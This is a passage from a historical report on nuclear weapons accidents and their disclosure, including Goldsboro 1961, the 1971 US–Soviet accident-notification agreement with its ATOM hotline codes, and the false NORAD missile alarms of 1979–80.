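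Other gaps come from the definition of an accident. The researchers removed two events that had been listed in 1968. In one, a nuclear warhead separated from a missile on the frigate USS Luce, fell about eight feet and was dented. They reclassified it as a "significant incident", below the threshold for the list. *Nuclear Accidents*, by the William J. Perry Project, an educational group, cites a 1970s study that counted at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. That figure counts weapons and includes much less serious events, so it does not prove that the Pentagon hid hundreds of accidents, but it does show how much of the safety record falls outside a list of the worst cases.

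Some omissions from the Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents are harder to defend. Maggelet and Oskins note that it leaves out four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, even though the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them at the time. The list also says that a nuclear-armed jet was lost from an aircraft carrier in 1965 "more than 500 miles from land", but researchers used the ship's records to show in 1989 that the carrier had been much closer to a Japanese island. Japan does not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, so the true location was diplomatically awkward.

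### Goldsboro, 1961

The list's largest omission is any account of the arming mechanisms in two hydrogen bombs that fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. The B-52 carrying them on airborne alert lost its right wing and broke up, and three of the eight crew members died. According to the Pentagon's summary of the accident, one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, the other broke apart on impact and "No explosion occurred". The summary also records that the Air Force dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland without recovering a piece containing uranium, and bought the right to control any future digging there.

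Sandia, a government laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, examined the two bombs within weeks of the Goldsboro accident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) published and explained Sandia's February 1961 report, which found that the aircraft's break-up had done much of what a crew would do in a deliberate attack. As the bombs left the aircraft, cords pulled out safety pins, which allowed generators to supply electricity. Both bombs began the sequence that leads to detonation.

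The bomb that landed by parachute came closest to detonating. Its final protection was an arming switch, controlled from the cockpit, that stayed on "safe". The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed for detonation.

Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, reviewed the accident again in 1969. He wrote that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that the aircraft's break-up had defeated two more. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that this left one simple low-voltage switch between the country and "a major catastrophe". The switch worked as designed, so the accident can also count as evidence that the last safeguard held. But the same type of switch failed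 in other incidents, and the crash moved the second bomb's switch to "armed".

Jones's review became public only in September 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it with a records request. Decades earlier, the physicist Ralph Lapp had made the same general claim, that a single switch prevented an explosion. The Center for Defense Information quoted him in 1981 when it complained that the Pentagon had played the accident down. But critics without the records also made mistakes, such as giving each bomb a yield of 24 megatons. Restricted Data's *Final Switch* (2013), by a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that Jones corrected a popular account's exaggerated yield but confirmed its main point. Because the government withheld the review, the public had to choose between a bland official summary and partly inaccurate accounts from critics.

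Engineers fixed the immediate fault despite the secrecy. A programme to remove the cords had already begun, and Sandia recommended extending it quickly to every similar bomb on airborne alert. The broader problem lasted much longer. In the mid-1970s Sandia identified four types of weapon, including the B28 type that had fallen on Palomares, that needed urgent attention because of the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four types were still a concern when Sandia reviewed the history in 1987.

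Information moved slowly even among people with clearances. A 1959 Sandia study had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services and recommended a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. The study also warned that an accidental explosion could provoke "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness", which gave officials a reason to fear publicity.

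Publicity helped curtail the flights. Senior defence officials had been trying for years to end airborne alert, and the Thule crash gave them the opportunity. Within days, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off these patrols. He knew about Goldsboro and later said that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented an explosion there, yet the flights continued for seven years after it. The contamination of the bay at Thule was known around the world, while only insiders knew the full details of Goldsboro, the more dangerous accident. Cost and the arrival of reliable long-range missiles also counted against the flights.

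### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons and hosted American bombers, also refuses to confirm or deny where nuclear weapons are. The Center for Defense Information identified the "overseas base" in the Pentagon's 1956 entry as Lakenheath in eastern England. A B-47 bomber slid off the runway there into a store holding three nuclear bombs. A retired American general later said that part of eastern England might have become "a desert" if the bombs' conventional explosives had gone off. That was probably an exaggeration, because none of the bombs' nuclear cores was in the building.

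British leaders did not always get reliable information from the United States. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower and his top military adviser, General Nathan Twining, reassured Prime Minister Harold Macmillan about the safety of American weapons. Neither man knew that the United States was about to introduce bombs with the nuclear core permanently sealed inside the explosives. Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, then pointed out that the assurances did not cover the new design, which could scatter plutonium in a crash.

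The Ministry of Defence has released brief accounts of accidents involving its own nuclear weapons, usually long afterwards and under pressure from journalists and campaigners. In one, a lorry carrying nuclear weapons slid off an icy road in Wiltshire in January 1987. The ministry also publishes guidance for the police, fire services and local councils on responding to an accident involving a nuclear convoy. Unlike a rule about press statements, this guidance gives emergency crews practical information in advance, without revealing when a convoy will pass.

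The Soviet Union rarely admitted nuclear weapons accidents before the late 1980s. Moscow did not announce the loss of the submarine K-129, which sank in the Pacific in March 1968 with nuclear missiles on board. The CIA secretly raised part of the wreck in 1974, and the American press exposed the operation the following year. Moscow was more open in October 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, when an explosion crippled the missile submarine K-219 near Bermuda. It informed Washington and published the news within about a day, while the submarine was still afloat, though American ships and aircraft would soon have found it anyway.

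Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia appears to have published an official list comparable to the Pentagon's. Researchers know most about Soviet submarine losses, because other navies could detect them and widows and surviving crew members later talked. They know far less about accidents at bomber bases, missile silos and weapons depots, so the longer American list is not evidence that American weapons were less safe.

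## The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents

After the accidents at Palomares and Thule, American officials had to decide what to tell friendly governments. Telling Moscow was a different problem, because an unexplained nuclear explosion might look like the start of a war. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. The agreement is the closest precedent for rivals promising to report secret military incidents to each other.

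The agreement requires each government to notify the other of several kinds of events that have happened or are planned. Each duty applies only if an event meets a condition called the notification threshold. The threshold for accidents is so high that neither the Palomares nor the Thule accident would clearly have met it.

### Why the two sides negotiated it

The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969 and aimed to limit long-range nuclear missiles and the defences against them. According to the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which prints the text with an official commentary, both delegations showed early on that they worried about accidental war. They set up two working groups. One considered what information to exchange after a nuclear incident, and the other how to improve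 the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The Soviet side also wanted a political understanding. In 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, handed a note to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, at a concert in Vienna. President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, discussed the note that July with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The State Department's declassified *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Kissinger thought the note almost suggested an alliance against countries that engaged in provocative acts.

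Moscow probably had China in mind, as the two countries had fought border clashes in 1969. The State Department's *Index* to its SALT records lists "provocative attacks" under its entry for China. A month before the conversation, Kissinger had told Nixon that Moscow wanted to limit missile defences to those needed against attacks by third countries. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence.

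The Americans wanted the notifications but not the alliance. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the technical side should cause no undue problem, but that the proposed cooperation would significantly change the international environment. Dobrynin replied that he had doubts about the cooperation clause himself and that it would not be a sticking point. The final text omits it. Its preamble describes the agreement as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", presumably to reassure allies as well as China.

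Kissinger also refused to agree to limits on missile defences unless the Soviet Union accepted limits on offensive missiles. The accident agreement limited no weapons, so the Americans could sign it separately without weakening that position. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) records Nixon's decision in August 1971 to go ahead "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT", provided his officials first consulted allies and Congress. He chose an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, does not need a Senate vote. The main SALT agreements followed in May 1972.

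The two sides found it harder to discuss how they would use their weapons. Lambert (1973), in a paper for the US arms control agency, describes an exchange about launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack but before any weapon has landed. The Americans called the policy "very dangerous". General Nikolai Ogarkov advised Semenov not to answer immediately, and later expressed resentment in private. The two governments would probably have needed much longer to agree on a text that required them to explain their launch procedures.

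### What the articles require

Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". Neither side has to describe its safeguards or meet a common standard. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its command system to the United States. It generally planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before retaliating, and knowing this would have reassured American officials if they had believed it.

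Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident involving "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" that "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The side that owns the weapon must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

Article 3 concerns early-warning systems, the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile attack. Each side must immediately notify the other if its system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. It applies whatever the cause, so it could cover an alarm that began with faulty software.

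Article 4 requires advance notice of a planned missile launch only if it will extend beyond the launching side's territory in the direction of the other side. This threshold depends on geography, so officials do not have to judge how dangerous a launch is. The other side can often check compliance because its early-warning system may detect the launch.

Article 5 deals with other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of being misinterpreted. It may also inform the other side, or ask it for information, when it thinks this would help to avert war. A government can therefore warn its rival about an event below the threshold in Article 2, but it does not have to.

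Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the two sides send other messages through diplomats. The remaining articles provide for consultations "as mutually agreed", give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature. The agreement has no withdrawal clause.

### The hotline and its code words

Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* explains that it began with cable and radio telegraph circuits, and that the two sides agreed in 1971 to add two satellite circuits and more terminals. Operators exchanged written messages by teletype, a machine that sends and prints text, not by telephone as is popularly imagined.

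*Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (Drennon, 1977), a Pentagon paper cleared for release in 2013, describes the procedure for exchanging messages with Moscow. The main American terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre. Before sending a message, staff there had to confirm with the White House that the text was authentic and the president had approved it. They sent messages in English and received Soviet ones in Russian, which usually took about ten minutes to translate. They could send two or three sentences about a nuclear accident to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval.

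To save time, the two sides signed a protocol on 30 September 1976 that gave each of them six prepared messages. It took effect six months later. An operator needed to send only the word "ATOM" and a number, and the other side would look up the full text.

| Code | Situation | Full message |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Gives notice and promises details |
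| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Gives notice and requests urgent clarification |
| ATOM 333 | Somebody or something has interfered with warning systems or their communications | Gives notice and requests urgent clarification |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon in a direction that could cause misunderstanding | Gives notice and promises details |
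| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident | Requests urgent clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the other side might misinterpret the sender's actions | Gives notice and promises details |

The protocol strengthened the agreement by requiring a government that receives a request for clarification (codes 222, 333 and 555) to urgently send the appropriate information it has. ATOM 444 also fills a gap by covering missiles that go off course, since Article 4 covers only planned launches. However, the country that launched the missile decides whether the situation warrants a message.

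### Which accidents would count

An accident must meet both conditions in Article 2, and many serious accidents would meet only one. Podvig distinguishes events that could start a chain leading to nuclear war, which are usually false alarms, from accidents that could set off a weapon. He thinks an accidental detonation would be significant but would probably not lead to escalation in most cases.

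The word "detonation" is ambiguous. The conventional explosives inside hydrogen bombs went off at both Palomares and Thule, so one could argue that nuclear weapons had detonated. The second condition would exclude most such accidents anyway, because a conventional explosion is unlikely to make anyone think that a nuclear war has begun. The word "possible" is more important, because it means that a government cannot wait until it has confirmed a nuclear explosion.

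The agreement did not exist when the two bombers crashed. If it had, it would probably have applied as follows:

| Incident | Possible nuclear detonation | Risk of nuclear war | Duty to notify Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palomares, 1966 | Yes, until searchers had found the bombs that fell on land | Low, because the collision was visible and Spain was a friendly country | Probably none |
| Thule, 1968 | Yes, from the fire on board until the crash | Real but brief, because an explosion could have destroyed a warning base | Arguable for a short time |
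| A weapon stolen by thieves who cannot arm it | No | Low | None |
| A weapon stolen by people who can arm it and may use it against the Soviet Union | Yes | High | Yes |

Thule is the hardest case, because the bomber was there to watch over the base. A nuclear explosion on board could have destroyed them both at once, which might have looked to Washington like a Soviet surprise attack. American commanders might then have prepared to retaliate, and Soviet commanders might have reacted to those preparations. A message to Moscow could have helped to explain the American preparations. Once officials knew that the bombs had not caused a nuclear explosion, the risk of war had passed, and any duty to notify had ended.

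The duty therefore applies to a near miss mainly while it is happening. The Goldsboro accident of 1961 came closer to a nuclear explosion than Thule did, but Article 2 would have given the Americans little reason to tell Moscow about it once the bombs were on the ground. The lesson about the arming switch would have stayed secret, even if Soviet engineers had relied on a similar design.

If a weapon is stolen, officials may not know whether the thieves can arm it or where they are taking it. A cautious government could treat the theft as a "possible detonation" and notify its rival, but a secretive one could argue that the weapon's locks made a detonation impossible. Article 5 would let either government warn the other without deciding whether a detonation was possible.

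The US Navy's 1978 definition of NUCFLASH contained almost the same two conditions as Article 2 of the agreement. Other serious nuclear accidents counted as Broken Arrows, so an officer who labelled an event a Broken Arrow had in effect decided that Article 2 did not apply. Article 2 would also not have covered an armed drone that crossed the Soviet border because of a software error, unless it carried a nuclear weapon.

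### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement gives neither government a way to verify that the other has reported its accidents. Neither may inspect the other's bases, question its crews or see its accident records. Spy satellites might detect a large explosion but would rarely show that a bomb's safety devices had failed.

The agreement requires immediate notification but sets no deadline in hours. It does not specify whether "immediate" is measured from when the accident happens, when headquarters hears about it, or when officials decide that it could lead to war. The 1976 codes shortened the time needed to send a message, but probably not the time needed to decide to send one. In an emergency, deciding is likely to take longer than sending the message.

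The agreement also does not require the sender to explain the cause. In the ATOM 111 message, the sender promises details but can choose which ones to give. A message about an accident like Goldsboro could have left out the arming switch.

Finally, no outside body decides whether an event met the threshold. Article 5 allows a government to act when "in its view" this is warranted, but Article 2 has no such phrase. A government that stayed silent therefore could not, in principle, defend itself simply by arguing that it had thought the risk was small. But the other side could in practice only complain or ask for consultations, and only if it learned of the event.

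These omissions made the agreement easier to accept, because neither side had to expose its weapons or procedures. They also leave the decision to the government with the most to hide. This matters less for preventing war, since a government that fears an accident could start a war has a strong reason to warn the other side. It is a serious weakness for learning from accidents, because a country can comply fully without revealing anything that would help the other side avoid the same fault.

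### Whether either side has sent an accident notification

No public document appears to show that either government has ever sent an accident notification under Article 2, though this does not prove that none was sent. Drennon noted in 1977 that former presidents had chosen not to release information about their hotline use, apart from the messages exchanged during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. He added only that the hotline had been used infrequently since then.

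At least two accidents after 1971 might have prompted a message under the agreement. In September 1977 a Soviet crew damaged the fuel tanks of a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka. The missile caught fire and exploded, and the warhead landed undamaged in the water. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in Arkansas. Podvig's account of the Kamchatka accident mentions no warning to Washington, but he cautions that documentary evidence on Soviet accidents is virtually nonexistent, so the omission is weak evidence that none was sent. There is no publicly known warning to Moscow about the Titan II. Both governments could have argued that an accident at home, with no nuclear explosion, created no risk of war.

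The nearest thing to an accident notification was Moscow's message about the explosion on the submarine K-219 in October 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent it to President Reagan two hours before the official news agency announced the accident. He assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination. If he was right, the accident fell below the threshold in Article 2 and the message was voluntary.

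The National Security Archive (2016) published a transcript of the Soviet leadership's discussion after the submarine sank. Gorbachev proposed informing the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the press, as he had done after the explosion. Some worried that the United States would salvage the wreck and study its design, but the head of the navy, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, said the design was outdated. The archive does not mention the 1971 agreement in its account, and attributes the openness to the damage done by secrecy about Chernobyl earlier that year and to the approaching summit with Reagan in Reykjavik. Moscow might have been less open if the submarine had been new or relations had been worse.

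There is also no known notification under Article 3, even though false alarms were common. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and investigators reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. Podvig's account does not mention any message to Washington. The same rule that excludes most near misses may explain this, because an alarm that operators quickly dismiss never creates a risk of war. American false alarms in 1979 and 1980 raised the same question about notifying Moscow.

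### The agreements that followed

France made an agreement with Moscow on preventing accidental nuclear war in July 1976, and Britain did so in October 1977. Both agreements require immediate notice of certain nuclear accidents. The French threshold appears somewhat lower than the American one, because it depends on whether the other side could regard the incident as harmful to it rather than on a risk of nuclear war. No accident notification under either agreement seems to be publicly known, and no party appears to have announced its withdrawal.

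The United States and the Soviet Union next built a channel for routine messages. The idea came largely from US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. A few months before the tense autumn of 1983, they proposed that the two countries voluntarily exchange information about actions the other might misinterpret, keep in close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism, and discuss their nuclear forces and doctrines (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023). At about the same time, the Pentagon recommended the more modest step of adding facsimile equipment to the hotline.

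The two governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened on 1 April 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. According to the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres exchange the notices that arms control agreements require and have no role in managing crises.

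The original list of messages for the centres covered missile launches but not accidents, so accident notifications still belong on the hotline. Either side may also send other messages "as a display of good will", so it could report an accident below the threshold. Messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, so the public might never learn of such a report.

The 1988 agreement on missile launches filled gaps in Article 4. The State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that earlier agreements had covered only some launches of long-range missiles. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, for example, required public warnings to ships and aircraft, but the warnings did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. Since 1988 each side has had to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic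 missile, in any direction. The notice must include the planned date, launch area and impact area.

The 1988 agreement protects secrets by limiting the detail required in launch notices. For a submarine launch, the notice needs to identify only a quarter of an ocean, or a named sea or bay, so it does not give away the submarine's position. The notifying side also decides how large an impact area to announce. A notice is valid for four days, so a delay within that period requires no further message. These rules give the other side's radar operators little more than they need to recognise a test.

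A notice helps only if it reaches those operators. In January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and apparently raised an alarm. Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement but had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the operators, and perhaps their command centre, most likely never received the announcement. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

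In 2013 Washington and Moscow also agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents, which shows that the two governments could extend a nuclear channel to software without writing a new treaty. In November 2024 Russia used the channel to warn the United States about 30 minutes before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The 1988 agreement did not require this notice because it covers only longer-range and submarine-launched missiles.

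The 1987 and 1988 agreements have unlimited duration, but either side can leave with 12 months' notice. These and the 1971 agreement appear to remain in force. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, which ended the additional notifications it had required.

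## False missile alarms in 1979 and 1980

At least four times between November 1979 and June 1980, American warning computers reported missiles that nobody had launched. Launch notices, which help radar operators recognise a real missile as harmless, are no use in such cases. The alarms harmed nobody, but two of them led nuclear bomber crews to start their engines.

### How the warning system worked

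The American early-warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and radars to track the missile itself minutes later. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of a Senate investigation, that the satellites and radars relied on different physical effects, so each could check the other.

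The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and to command centres in the Pentagon and Maryland. All three also received some data directly from the sensors.

Officers evaluated a suspicious signal in up to three conference calls. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, who could order steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would include the president. Nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

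### 9 November 1979

On 9 November the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. A headline in a later National Security Archive collection gives the number of missiles as 1,400. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the picture was just what operators would expect of an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and missiles. Officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars and found no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. By the State Department's account, every command had identified the data as false in less than six minutes.

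By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. The State Department told allies that no strategic nuclear unit had taken any step towards advanced alert. The department had an obvious motive to play the event down, while the Union may have mixed in details of the June alarms.

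According to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data "inexplicably" reached the live displays. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and four months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused one for lack of funds.

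### 3 and 6 June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller still ordered the bomber and tanker crews on alert to start their engines, because aircraft on the ground might not survive an attack. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. SAC's screen then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched ones.

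According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no comparable second source to check its data against.

The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the episode and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. The Pacific commander's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as was routine for such a conference. It took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack and stayed in the air for several hours.

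NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and SAC crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference and that the president's command aircraft did not move.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To show that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens showed no attack because it could not see what its equipment was sending. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

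The best-known story about these alarms probably describes the one in June 1980. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to November, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June. The hour and the repeated 2s in the missile count fit the June alarm, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November, so he may have merged the two.

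### How the news reached Moscow

The November alarm leaked to the press within about two days. Officials told reporters that it had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders, according to *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a report reposted by NTI. This was meant to reassure, but it alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a secret message from him on 13 November. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance included it in a memorandum (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He objected that the world could be on the brink of disaster without the president's knowledge, and insisted that such errors be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

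Washington had not told Brezhnev about the alert. He referred only to "reports", and nobody has established whether Soviet intelligence had noticed it independently. The reports seem to have been right that the president did not know at the time. When Senator Gary Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had informed Carter or Brown, its officers answered that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

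American officials disagreed about Brezhnev's motives. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the message was the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign". The Soviet news agency TASS had published similar comments, and NATO was to decide in December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Odom wanted a sharp reply, but Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, saw no need for another protest. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Shulman's argument.

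In a memo of 16 November, released by the State Department, Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He asked whether Americans would not worry if they heard of a similar Soviet alert. His own draft reply called Soviet concern understandable and explained that the press accounts were incomplete. Vance accidentally approved a harsher version and, though he reportedly disliked it, did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a mid-level official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government replied on 19 December that its concern had been "profound and natural".

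Allies learned more. On 28 November, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed diplomats to brief NATO governments on the test data, the response and Brezhnev's message, partly to stop Moscow from exploiting the incident. The Dutch defence ministry had already received some facts on 14 November because it expected a question in parliament. The briefing contained at least one error, attributing the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that had not happened.

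On 16 June, Soviet ambassador Dobrynin also asked Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor, about the June alarms. Muskie told him that human judgement would prevent false signals from creating a danger of war.

### Whether the 1971 agreement required a warning

Article 3 of the 1971 agreement arguably applied to the American alarms because it required reporting of unidentified objects that could create a risk of war, whatever caused the alarm. On 9 November, officers saw hundreds of apparent missiles and could not know at first that they were not real. Fighters and a command aircraft were taking off, which Soviet observers might have misread. If the duty to report began only after officers had confirmed that the objects were real, the warning could come too late to prevent a war.

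Article 3 may not have applied, however, because no sensor had detected anything. The June fault was in the equipment that transmitted results, and the November data came from a test. Article 3 also covers "interference" with warning systems, but that word suggests an outside cause. It is also doubtful that the errors created a risk of war, since officers recognised each one within minutes and never began the conference that would have included the president.

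A warning would also have been hard to send in time. The hotline procedure that Drennon described required the president's approval, but Carter did not know about the November alarm while it lasted. The prepared message for unidentified objects, ATOM 222, asked the other side for urgent clarification. Moscow could truthfully have replied that it had launched nothing, but American officers would have had little reason to believe it. The message might have frightened Soviet commanders more than the alert did.

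Article 3 arguably applied to the November alarm for a few minutes and hardly at all to the June alarms. Article 5 offered a better basis for a voluntary message, because it concerned actions that the other side might misinterpret. ATOM 666 was written for such cases, although it referred to a "nuclear incident", a term the agreement did not define. Once the alarm was over, Washington had no clear duty to explain it.

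Brezhnev did not mention the agreement in his complaint. He may have thought it did not apply, or wanted to avoid setting a precedent for Soviet false alarms. Outsiders may have been unable to judge how the coded messages applied, because the protocol that created them may have remained entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

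### The Senate investigation

On 20 June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members, Democrat Gary Hart and Republican Barry Goldwater, to investigate the false alarms. They finished classified and unclassified reports by 9 October. The public therefore had a technical explanation within about four months, much sooner than it got one for the arming switches at Goldsboro.

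The senators counted the conferences in each period:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* added the 78 and the 69 and reported 147 false alarms. The total is easy to misread because the system routinely checked heat sources other than launches. The satellites picked these up because they had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch.

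Only two of the four threat assessment conferences resulted from computer faults. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Odom, who took that call at four in the morning, told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The conference in March 1980 followed a real Soviet training launch. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, writes that the predicted path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

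The counts leave out the most important category, false data from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. NORAD kept no records of these faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year, so nobody could tell whether they were becoming more common. The public did not learn of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, until the government declassified a memorandum from Brown decades later.

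Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. They were less sure that the same people could have handled a real attack that followed stray data, because there had been "an air of confusion" even after the officers recognised the error. They also criticised the division of the system among several Air Force commands and purchasing rules that treated warning computers like payroll computers. An upgrade typically took five to seven years.

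NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts.
- The routine test messages no longer looked like attack warnings.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews.
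- A separate test centre began operating on 29 September 1980.

NORAD had failed to get money for a separate test computer before November 1979. The alarms, and probably the publicity, made the need urgent, and the test centre got its approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

Brown relied on "human safeguards" and told Carter in June that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action, though he also called the situation "very serious". The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* he argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for flaws in the system's design, and that the same false data might have provoked a more dangerous response during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The 1980 changes addressed part of this criticism by altering how the posts checked messages as well as replacing parts. *Tactical Warning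 and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, attributed the false warnings to a faulty chip and lax test procedures. It found that the system still used incompatible computers and that the main command centre was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

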